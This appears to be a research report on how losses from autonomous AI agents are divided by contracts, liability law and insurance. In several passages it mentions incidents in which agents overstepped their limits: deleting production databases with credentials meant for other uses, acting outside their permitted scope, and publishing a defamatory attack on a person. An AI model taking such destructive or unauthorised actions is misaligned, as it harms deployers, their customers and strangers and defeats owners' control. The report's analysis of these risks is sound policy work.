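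Firms also seem to skip inexpensive checks. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) describes a study by the software company Syskit in which only 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) covers a survey in which 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% could audit every action. Trout and colleagues cite a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

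Agents exceed their limits, but survey results differ on how often this leads to incidents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey by the research firm EMA. The Cloud Security Alliance published two studies within a week of each other in April 2026. The first was commissioned by Zenity, which sells security software for AI. Zenity's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their permissions and 47% had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. The second study, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), put the share with agent-related incidents at 65%. The 18-point difference probably reflects who answered and what they counted as an incident.

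These results support Choi's premise that controls have fallen behind, but they don't test the assumption behind the paradox, which is that agents get wider access as they become more capable. None of these surveys compares the permissions of weaker and stronger agents. Choi concedes that the Cloud Security Alliance data are consistent with the assumption but don't establish it.

One result in the access survey even points the other way, since more than half of the respondents said that agents at least sometimes inherit access intended for people or other systems. An agent that inherits an employee's permissions gets the same access whichever model it runs on. But a more capable agent may do more with it. A weaker agent than the one at PocketOS might have stopped at the first error message. Damage could therefore grow with capability even if a firm never changes its access rules, though by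 a different route from the one Choi describes.

Anthropic's usage records give the assumption some indirect support. Human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, so the tasks that call for the most capable agents also seem to get the least supervision. But less supervision does not necessarily mean more access. A direct test would compare the same agents' permissions in the same firms before and after a change of model.

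### Losses larger than the firm can pay

Choi's firm ignores losses that fall on outsiders. A small firm may also ignore losses for which it is legally responsible, because it could never pay them. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

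If a deployer has $1 million in assets and a 1% chance of causing a $10 million loss, the expected harm is $100,000. But the firm can lose at most $1 million, so it counts an expected cost of only $10,000. If the agent brings in $50,000, the firm will deploy it even though the expected harm is twice the gain.

The firm will also be too careless with the agents it does deploy. A safeguard that halves the chance of the accident is worth $50,000 to the potential victims but only $5,000 to the firm, so the firm won't pay $20,000 for it.

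Shavell found that carelessness is a smaller problem under negligence, where an injurer who took proper care owes nothing, than under strict liability, where the injurer pays regardless. Suppose a firm would have to pay $1 million for an accident, and proper care costs $9,000 and cuts the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.2%. Under strict liability, proper care reduces the firm's expected payment from $10,000 to $2,000, saving less than it costs. Under negligence, it eliminates the full $10,000, so the firm takes proper care. This depends on a court being able to tell what proper care for an agent would have been.

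A small effect in the opposite direction makes safety cheaper for a nearly bankrupt firm than its price suggests, because the money the firm spends on safety might otherwise have gone to victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance for the most advanced AI, describes this effect, drawing on work by the economist Randolph Beard. With a 1% chance of an accident, the effect lowers the firm's effective cost for a $20,000 safeguard by at most about $200.

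The problem probably affects young software companies more than banks. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies it to start-ups that sell AI legal help, because they often have limited funds and could face liabilities far above their assets. Many also limit their liability in their terms of service. A large company could pay a $10 million claim, but even it may give too little weight to a failure that would ruin thousands of customers at once.

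Requiring deployers to hold a minimum amount of assets would help, but Shavell (2005) pointed out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such a rule also excludes poorer firms whose activity would do more good than harm. Compulsory insurance can make a firm pay for more of the expected harm through its premium, but it can also weaken the firm's incentive to take care if the insurer can't observe what the firm does.

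### Competitive pressure

Choi models a firm with no competitors. Competition could increase deployment, because a firm that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't. In the worked example, a firm that acted in everyone's interest would make a profit of 1.2, while a rival that ignored the effects on outsiders would make 2. The rival could use the difference to cut prices or expand. Choi notes that competition might also lead firms to adopt a more capable system that would reduce profits for a firm without competitors.

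Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this pressure to grow. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing improves, but the cost of checking the result falls much less because it depends on human time. The share of agents' work that people can afford to check therefore shrinks. Deploying unchecked agents becomes the profitable choice because firms keep the gains and pass much of the risk to others. Using AI to check AI may not solve the problem, since both can have the same blind spots. The argument is plausible for long and complicated tasks, but much less so for work such as adding up invoices, where software can check the answer cheaply.

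Some executives report this pressure. BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) presents a survey of 2,360 executives, including 640 chief executives. Half of the chief executives thought their job depended on getting AI right. When asked how they felt about investing in AI, 26% of those in Britain and 23% in the United States chose "pressured to act or risk falling behind", compared with 3% in India. Most of the others said they were confident that AI would pay off. A chief executive who could lose the job for moving slowly has a personal reason to take risks that the company's shareholders might not want.

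Competition can also reward care if customers can see it. Railway changed its deletion rules within days of Jer Crane's public complaint. But a wholesaler's customers can't inspect its order agent's permissions, so they have no reason to pay more for a well-controlled agent.

### Reasons firms may be too cautious

A deployer doesn't capture all the benefits of its agents either. Customers may get lower prices or faster service, and other firms may learn from its experience. AI legal services could help people who can't afford a lawyer, and those clients would get most of the benefit. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* argues that relying on liability alone could make firms too cautious when a technology is new and its risks are uncertain.

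Choi's model has no term for benefits to others. Suppose each unit of deployment also gives outsiders a benefit v. The best deployment in the worked example then becomes 0.8 + v. If v is 1.2, the firm's own choice of 2 is right, and if v is larger, the firm deploys too little. The best security spending per unit stays at 2.6, so benefits to others can justify more deployment but not the firm's lower spending on security.

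Some of a deployer's losses are larger than the cost to society. If a restaurant leaves Harrow after the delivery mix-up and buys its next ovens from a rival wholesaler, Harrow loses the whole sale, but the rival gains it, so society loses only the extra trouble of switching. Firms whose customers can leave easily may therefore be more careful than the damage warrants.

The best-known evidence of caution is the BCG survey's finding that 60% had slowed their use of AI for fear of errors. *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (Apotheker, 2026) reports that these were chief executives, mostly of companies with revenue above $500 million, not business leaders in general. Still, 94% of organisations planned to keep investing even if AI didn't pay off in 2026.

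A firm that slows its rollout may still be deploying too much. The firm in the worked example cuts its deployment from 7 to 2 for fear of breaches, and would truthfully tell a survey that it had slowed down, but it still deploys more than twice as much as would be best for everyone. A firm can also slow down because it has been careless about access. If it hasn't reviewed its agents' permissions, it has good reason to fear what they might do, and it may find it easier to delay a project than to fix the permissions.

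### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful missing figure is the ratio of outsiders' losses to the deployer's own, after any compensation. Investigators could estimate it by taking a sample of incidents, including unpublicised ones, and asking the customers involved how much they lost.

Researchers would also need to value the benefits to others. They could measure whether firms that hear about a failure change their agents' permissions, and whether those firms then have fewer similar failures. Without an estimate of these benefits, a high ratio of outside losses would show that firms spend too little on security, but not that they deploy too much.

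If the judgment-proof problem affects how firms deploy agents, firms with few assets should give their agents wider access and spend less on security per agent than richer firms using agents for the same work. Researchers could test this now. Because small firms may also lack security staff, a fair test would compare firms of similar size that differ only in what they stand to lose, such as subsidiaries with and without a parent company's guarantee.

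Choi proposes testing the paradox by checking whether firms where breaches are costly and access controls are weak expand deployment more slowly, or reduce it, as AI improves. If those firms steadily deploy more with each improvement, the paradox doesn't describe them.

Breaches cost more than average in finance, but most firms in the Bank of England's survey had deployed agents, so they don't seem to be retreating from better AI. Almost none gave the agents much autonomy. These firms appear to use capable agents widely but give them little authority, an option that Choi's main model leaves out. Choi sketches something similar in an extension, where firms with weak controls shift towards uses that need less authority. A single survey can't show whether firms limit agents' authority because they fear their own losses, their customers' losses or their regulators.

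## How contracts and liability law divide the loss

When an agent makes a mistake, the deployer's contracts with its vendors usually entitle it to very little compensation. People without a contract rely on liability law, which protects them fairly well if an agent injures them or damages their property, but poorly if they lose only time or income, as most of the people affected in the PocketOS case did.

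### What vendors promise and exclude

Vendors mostly sell to businesses on standard terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to companies that use its models, and Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* applies to companies that use Cursor, the coding agent in the PocketOS case. For cloud hosting, AWS (2026) has a single customer agreement, and Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) covers its larger customers, though PocketOS may have been on other terms. The table also includes OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, which OpenAI may have revised since.

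| Seller | Promise about performance | Cap on what it pays | Losses it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | 12 months' fees | Indirect losses, lost profits, lost data |
| OpenAI | Service matches its documentation | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Indirect losses, lost profits |
| Anysphere | Service substantially matches its documentation | 12 months' fees, with the same exceptions | Indirect losses, lost data, revenue and profits |
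| AWS | None | 12 months' fees for the service at fault | Indirect losses, value of the customer's content, lost profits, downtime |
| Railway | No deliberately harmful code | 12 months' fees, except for fraud, gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Indirect losses, loss or recovery of data, lost profits |

All five vendors sell their services "as is", apart from the promises in the table, so the customer accepts most faults. A promise that the service will match its documentation could help a customer if an advertised safeguard failed, but vendors are unlikely to write in their documentation that an agent will always show good judgement.

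The caps are similar, but their exceptions differ. If Railway is grossly negligent, meaning careless far beyond an ordinary mistake, neither its cap nor its exclusions apply. Gross negligence also removes Anysphere's cap, but not its separate exclusion of lost data, revenue and profits. A customer whose database was deleted could therefore prove that Anysphere was grossly negligent and still recover little.

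People who use Cursor without a master agreement can recover less. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, the company pays at most six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Someone paying $20 a month could recover no more than $120.

Courts don't enforce every limit on liability. Californian law governs Railway's terms and, outside Europe, Anthropic's. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. A court might also refuse to apply a cap to gross negligence. Neither exception helps a deployer whose vendor made an ordinary mistake. Large customers can often negotiate higher caps, but they rarely publish them.

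### Who answers for the agent's actions

Vendors' terms make the customer responsible for what an agent does. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the customer decides what access and authority to give agents, must supervise them as closely as the task requires, and is responsible for their actions, including any purchases. AWS makes customers responsible for everything that happens in their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. If an agent found a stray password and used it to delete data, the customer would ordinarily bear the loss.

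Under Anysphere's terms, customers who turn on the setting that lets Cursor run code without asking accept all the risks, including data loss and system outages. In June 2025, a month before the Replit deletion, the company also added a general warning that users bear the risks of relying on Cursor's suggestions (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*).

These clauses are awkward for deployers, because the main reason to buy an agent is to avoid checking each step. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) argues that vendors' disclaimers leave users with uncompensated losses. It also argues that organisations keep human sign-off partly so that someone is accountable for costly mistakes, which reduces what the agent saves them.

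An indemnity is a promise to pay for claims that other people bring. All five vendors offer one for claims over copyright and other intellectual property, such as patents, but none promises to cover a claim over a deleted database, a wrong payment or an injury. If someone sues a deployer because the agent's code copied a competitor's program, the vendor may cover the claim without a cap, but the deployer has to cover the loss itself if the same code wipes a customer's records.

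For other kinds of harm, the indemnities in these contracts protect the vendor. AWS customers must cover AWS for any third-party claim about their use of its services, including disputes with their own users. OpenAI asks for the same protection against claims about applications its customers build. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower and covers claims over the customer's data or prohibited uses. A start-up that builds an agent on OpenAI's model could therefore have to pay OpenAI's legal costs if the agent harmed a stranger who then sued OpenAI.

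### A $2 million loss

Suppose the order agent at Harrow, the hypothetical kitchen wholesaler, deletes the order database and sends the wrong addresses to a haulage firm. The losses total $2 million. Harrow spends $400,000 on rebuilding its records and loses $800,000 in profit. Restaurants and other customers lose $700,000, and misdirected lorries do $100,000 of damage to strangers' walls and gates.

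Harrow pays its agent vendor $60,000 a year, on the same terms as Anysphere's, and its cloud provider $24,000 a year for the database, on AWS's terms. Harrow's own terms limit what it owes customers to the price of the affected orders, $150,000. The table assumes that this limit holds and that a court orders Harrow to pay the strangers in full. The middle column shows Harrow's best case, in which both vendors are in breach of contract and pay up to their caps. In the last column, the exclusions apply and the vendors pay nothing.

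| Party | Vendors pay up to their caps | Exclusions apply |
|---|---|---|
| Agent vendor | $60,000 | $0 |
| Cloud provider | $24,000 | $0 |
| Model developer | $0 | $0 |
| Harrow | $1,366,000 | $1,450,000 |
| Harrow's customers | $550,000 | $550,000 |
| Strangers | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

Even in the better case, Harrow recovers $84,000, about 4% of the total loss. The outcome in the last column is more likely, because Harrow let the agent act without confirmation and most of its own loss is lost data and profits. If Harrow proved that the agent vendor was grossly negligent, the $60,000 cap would not apply. Harrow could then try to reclaim the $250,000 it had paid to customers and strangers, unless a court treated those payments as indirect losses too.

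The model developer's contract is with the agent vendor, not Harrow. The vendor might pay the developer $3 million a year on behalf of all its customers. Under Anthropic's terms, the developer's liability would then be capped at $3 million, which is more than the whole loss. But the vendor has paid Harrow at most $60,000, so it can't claim more than that from the developer.

### Customers and strangers

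Deployers use the same methods on their own customers. In the example, a sentence in Harrow's terms leaves its customers with $550,000 of the loss, though they probably did not know that an agent would handle their orders. Railway likewise excludes liability for its customers' lost data and requires them to keep their own backups. A software company that hosts with Railway can put similar clauses in its own terms, so the loss moves down the chain to businesses that know less and less about its cause.

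Consumer law in many countries strikes out unfair contract terms, and British law prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Courts usually enforce the terms that two companies agree between themselves.

The strangers never agreed to these terms, so neither Harrow's $150,000 limit nor the agent vendor's $60,000 cap binds them. But they can't rely on the contracts either. Anysphere's agreement, for instance, gives rights only to the parties and Anysphere's affiliates. If Anysphere had promised Harrow that an agent would ask before deleting anything, a householder with a broken wall could not sue for breach of that promise. The householder would have to show that someone in the chain was at fault or had supplied a defective product.

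### Negligence, agency and product liability

To win a negligence claim, the householder must prove that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the damage. American courts sometimes judge reasonable care by Judge Learned Hand's test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If Harrow's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss, the expected harm is $20,000 a year. A confirmation step that halves the risk would prevent $10,000 of that harm, so if the step costs $3,000, Harrow is careless under this test to omit it.

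Nobody can reliably estimate how likely a new kind of agent is to cause harm, so courts will probably look at what other firms do and what the defendant could have foreseen. Published accounts of failures affect both. After the PocketOS deletion, Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift, and that agents therefore use the platform differently from people. A firm that suffers a similar deletion in 2027 will find it hard to argue that the loss was unforeseeable. Early deployers' failures can therefore raise the standard of care for later adopters.

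In negligence cases, courts in common-law countries generally refuse to compensate financial loss that doesn't follow from an injury or property damage, unless the two sides had a special relationship. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost trade when a gas leak emptied their neighbourhood. A driver who misses a day's work because a rental firm has lost a booking would face the same obstacle. Even if the legal system applied its rules perfectly, part of the outsiders' loss (T in the earlier comparison) would go uncompensated.

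In agency law, an "agent" is a person who has agreed to act for someone else, so an AI agent doesn't qualify. According to a comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Deployers therefore lack a defense that employers have. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee had abandoned the job to do something personal, but a company can't make that argument about a tool.

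Some scholars would nevertheless apply the rules for employees to AI agents. An employer pays for an employee's negligence at work even if it hired and supervised the employee carefully. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, argue that courts should judge what AI does by objective standards of reasonable conduct and hold the people and companies behind it responsible. Under such a rule, the householder would only need to show that a reasonable order clerk would not have sent the lorries, and would not have to find the mistake in Harrow's permissions.

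Under product liability law, a manufacturer pays for injury or property damage caused by a defective product it sells, and in many cases the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product or a service. They agree more that a business usually can't use product liability to recover lost profits. The householder might have a product liability claim against the agent's vendor, but the restaurants and Harrow itself probably wouldn't.

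### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its AI came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The chatbot there replied that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that stated the opposite. Moffatt bought tickets for about C$1,640 and then applied for the discount. Air Canada refused it and later offered a C$200 coupon.

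Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

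Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. That claim requires a duty of care, a careless untrue statement, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer, so the usual bar on claims for purely financial loss did not apply. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

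Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract with passengers, but it didn't give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. A company that did so might do better with the same argument. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, not an agent that took an action. The tribunal's reasoning would apply at least as strongly to an agent that had issued the refund itself, since the company would have given it that power. The tribunal didn't decide whether the chatbot's vendor should have paid any of the money Air Canada owed.

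### Suits that reach the vendor

Since then, American courts have begun to decide claims against vendors. Trout and colleagues describe rising stakes, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Most of these cases still concern chatbots or software that makes recommendations, and few have reached a final judgment.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the closest case to a suit against the vendor of an autonomous agent. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened candidates with Workday's software, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed. It reasoned that Workday could count as the employers' legal agent because they had allegedly delegated to its software the job of rejecting candidates, which their own staff would traditionally do. In May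 2025 the court allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated. Plaintiffs who make the same argument against other vendors will probably quote any advertising that presents agents as replacements for employees.

Megan Garcia brought product liability claims against Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbot heavily. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its messages. The court also allowed claims against Google, which had allegedly supplied part of the technology. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the design was defective. If other courts adopt the same reasoning, a model developer could face claims from people harmed by an agent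 that another company built.

In an earlier Georgia case, ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host, Mark Walters, to embezzlement. The court applied ordinary negligence principles and ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. It did not consider releasing a fallible model negligent in itself. Someone in Scott Shambaugh's position would have a stronger claim in one respect, because the agent published its attack publicly, whereas the only person who read ChatGPT's output about Walters had reason to doubt it.

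*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns the actions of an agent, Perplexity's browser Comet, which can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, reasoning that Comet needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. OpenAI's terms make users responsible for what their agents do, but Amazon sued Perplexity rather than Comet's users. One lawsuit against Perplexity could stop every Comet user at once, while suing shoppers individually would have been slow and angered Amazon's own customers.

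### New statutes

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI caused it autonomously. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would presumably fail under this rule.

AB 316 doesn't make anyone strictly liable. A defendant can still argue that its AI didn't cause the damage, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The law also doesn't divide responsibility between vendor and deployer, so each can still blame the other.

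The European Union has gone further for consumers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that day to put it into national law. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim shows it is likely.

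The directive mostly makes vendors pay. It covers the makers of both the finished product and any defective component, so a model developer could be liable alongside the company that built the agent. A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the agent outside the original maker's control. No company can exclude or limit this liability by contract, so the caps in vendors' terms don't apply to these claims.

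However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. PocketOS and the car rental firms would get nothing for lost bookings. In the Harrow example, a restaurant couldn't claim for opening late either, but a European householder could claim for a broken garden wall. Students who permanently lost homework because of a defective agent might have a small claim.

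Vendors, as manufacturers, can still avoid liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. It may help vendors most in the early years, when little is known about how agents fail, and leave the first victims without compensation. The defence weakens as failures become public. The directive also holds vendors responsible for defects that arise after the sale from updates under their control.

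The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for individuals and companies to prove fault in negligence claims involving AI. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal that October. A European business harmed by an agent must therefore rely on its contracts and on national law, which varies by country.

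### Should the deployer or the vendor pay?

Guido Calabresi, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. With agents, that is often the deployer. Harrow decides what its agent can access, and restricting a password may take ten minutes. Xu and colleagues add that the same model can be harmless in a test environment, costly in a live system and catastrophic in a regulated financial process. The deployer knows which of these settings the model is running in, but the vendor may not. If vendors had to pay for every loss, they would probably charge all customers more, and careful deployers would subsidise careless ones.

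Other faults are much cheaper for a vendor to fix than for deployers to guard against. Suppose 1,000 deployers each expect to lose $3,000 a year from the same fault. Each could protect itself for $1,500, or $1.5 million in total, while the vendor could fix the fault for all of them for $500,000. The vendor is the right party to act, but under standard terms it pays almost none of the $3 million in losses, so its only financial reason to fix the fault is to keep its customers. That seems to have been enough to make Railway act after the PocketOS deletion, but a fault that nobody publicises may go unfixed for longer.

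Vendors can answer that their customers accepted the bargain in exchange for a lower price. The vendor in this example would raise its price by up to $3,000 a customer if the law forced it to cover the losses, and deployers might be no better off. This argument is reasonable when buyers know how often an agent fails, but early deployers don't, so they can't tell whether a cheap agent is reliable. It also doesn't justify leaving losses with strangers, who didn't get the lower price.

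Making both parties liable can give each a reason to take care. If a court finds Harrow 70% responsible for the $100,000 of damage to strangers' property and the vendor 30%, Harrow should pay $70,000 and the vendor $30,000. In California, the strangers could collect the full amount for such financial losses from either company, which protects them if one cannot pay. The companies would then settle up with each other, but Harrow may have agreed in the contract to bear all the risks of automatic execution. Joint liability therefore helps victims, but it changes the vendor's incentives only if victims sue the vendor or the law prevents it from shifting its share back to the deployer.

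### Strict liability and useful deployment

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for strict liability for harm from advanced AI. The usual objection is that this would deter firms from useful deployments. Choi's model can help assess this objection, again assuming that outsiders lose 44 cents for every dollar the firm loses in a breach. Suppose a negligence rule excuses the firm from paying outsiders if it spends 2.6 per unit of deployment on security, the best level for everyone. Under strict liability, the firm always pays outsiders' losses in full.

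| | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 2 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Security per unit | 2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Expected loss to outsiders | 2.64 | 2.09 | 0.88 |
| Who bears that loss | Outsiders | Outsiders | The firm |
| Total for everyone | −0.64 | −0.29 | 0.32 |

A negligence rule corrects the firm's spending on security but barely reduces deployment, because a careful firm pays nothing for the harm that still occurs. Strict liability corrects both security spending and deployment. It leads to much less deployment, as critics say, but in this example the deployment it prevents would have done more harm than good.

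The result changes if outsiders also benefit from deployment. With the earlier benefit of 1.2 per unit, the best level of deployment is 2. The firm deploys 1.9 under negligence, for a total of about 2.0, but only 0.8 under strict liability, for a total of 1.28. A supporter of strict liability could reply that the government should pay firms for the benefits, instead of making accident victims pay for them. That would be fairer, but someone would first have to measure the benefits.

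Evidence from medicine suggests that it matters who in the supply chain is liable. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied American medical implants in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). After a wave of lawsuits around 1990, companies that supplied plastics for implants faced a much greater risk of being sued. Implants were a tiny part of their business, and some large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Innovation in implants fell sharply. In 1998, Congress passed a law protecting the suppliers.

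*Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), by the same economists, found that patenting of medical devices fell when American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. Their explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want to buy safer devices. Agents may differ from implants, since a model developer is less likely to stop selling to other companies when those sales are a large part of its business. But the two studies suggest that liability for deployers could increase demand for safer agents, while heavy liability for a distant supplier could cut off useful products along with dangerous ones.

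## How insurers exclude, cover and price agent risk

A deployer can transfer some of its remaining losses to an insurer by paying a premium. Much business insurance wording predates agents, so whether a policy pays for an agent's mistake can depend on terms written without agents in mind. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding AI from their most common liability policy, and a few specialists sell policies that expressly cover it.

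### Silent coverage

Suppose Harrow's order agent sends a lorry to the wrong address, where it knocks down a garden wall. Harrow's general liability policy covers damage to other people's property. It doesn't mention AI, but it would probably pay because it doesn't require a human to have made the mistake. Trout and colleagues report that such silent coverage accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in March 2026.

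Several of these researchers stand to gain if other policies replace it. The study's title page lists four people, including the lead author, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, although a note inside lists only three. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali or the brokers Aon and Tysers.

Silent coverage can leave a deployer in a dispute with its insurer just when it needs the money, even if the coverage seemed free. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, point out that insurer and deployer can disagree about whether the AI caused the loss, was the product that failed, or was a tool that someone used. The insurer, meanwhile, has charged nothing for the risk and doesn't know how many of its customers run agents. Its cyber, professional and management liability teams may each settle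 a few AI claims without anyone noticing a pattern.

Insurers have faced unclear coverage before, with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, companies claimed under property policies that had never mentioned malware, and the drug company Merck fought its insurers over a loss of about $1.4 billion until they settled in January 2024. The Lloyd's of London market responded to such claims by requiring property policies to state whether they cover or exclude cyber losses. Trout and colleagues want regulators to set a deadline for insurers to do the same for AI.

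### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many American insurers use. Insurers can choose to add its three AI exclusions to a policy. The table gives Verisk's description of them, as reported by the trade magazine Claims Journal and republished by Carrier Management. It also includes a broader exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley.

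| Exclusion | Policies it amends | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
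| Berkley PC 51380 | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Claims over the use or development of AI, a failure to spot other people's AI content, the company's AI policies, or a breach of legal duties concerning AI |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation, so CG 40 48 alone would remove a company's cover if its agent published an attack like the one on Scott Shambaugh. CG 40 47 would remove that cover as well as cover for the garden wall. CG 35 08 matters mainly to vendors, because the policy it amends covers harm from goods and work that a business has already delivered.

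ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". That definition covers both agents built on language models and simple chatbots, which are usually much less dangerous. The phrase "arising out of" is also broad, and American courts often read it to require only a loose causal link. Harrow's insurer could therefore rely on the exclusion even though a haulier's driver hit the wall, because the agent had sent him there.

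The ISO exclusions would have made little difference to coverage for the deletions at PocketOS, SaaStr or DataTalks.Club. ISO's standard general liability policy covers property damage only when the property is tangible, and it states that electronic data isn't. A company that loses its own database would claim on its cyber insurance. If its customers sue because the service failed, it would claim on its professional liability (errors and omissions) insurance, and Berkley's exclusion could leave it without coverage there. Leung and colleagues compared public descriptions of the exclusions with a list of 55 AI threats and judged that Berkley's form excluded 39. They judged that the ISO wording clearly excluded only three, though a court could read it more broadly.

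AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed AI exclusions of their own, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. Insurers don't have to use the forms they file. In 2026, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO wording, told Claims Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would hold back, because companies that use AI everywhere are less likely to buy a policy that excludes it. No leading court decision had yet interpreted the exclusions.

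### Cyber policies that assume an attacker

Most cyber insurance policies pay only after a security event, such as a break-in or a theft by an employee, so they may not cover a company whose own agent deletes data. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes an agent that a company has given access to its network to fix security flaws. If the agent exploits a flaw and exposes customer data, the company suffers a loss even though no hacker was involved and perhaps no unauthorised access took place.

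PocketOS would have been a borderline case. An insurer could argue that the company's own software had used the company's own token. PocketOS could reply that it had created the token to manage web addresses and nobody had authorised any other use. Alexey Grigorev would have had a weaker argument at DataTalks.Club, because he saw the deletion command and let it run. Some cyber policies also cover system failures and staff mistakes, so both outcomes would depend on the exact wording of the policy.

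According to Claims Journal, insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policy wording, and most are clarifying how it applies to AI instead of excluding AI. QBE's head of cyber said its policies would still pay if an AI-related event led to a conventional cyber incident. That assurance doesn't help a deployer whose agent causes a loss without such an incident. Beazley added what it calls a clarifying endorsement in September. Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026) describes it as stating how the policy treats AI-related attacks, so it may be more useful to a company attacked by someone else's agent than to one whose own agent makes a mistake.

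Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions. One would exclude losses from failures of a single model or platform that hit many companies at once. Another would exclude losses from agents that work as designed but make an expensive decision, such as a purchasing agent that buys a year's stock just before prices fall. An insurer could reasonably call that a business risk, but deployers buy agents to make such decisions.

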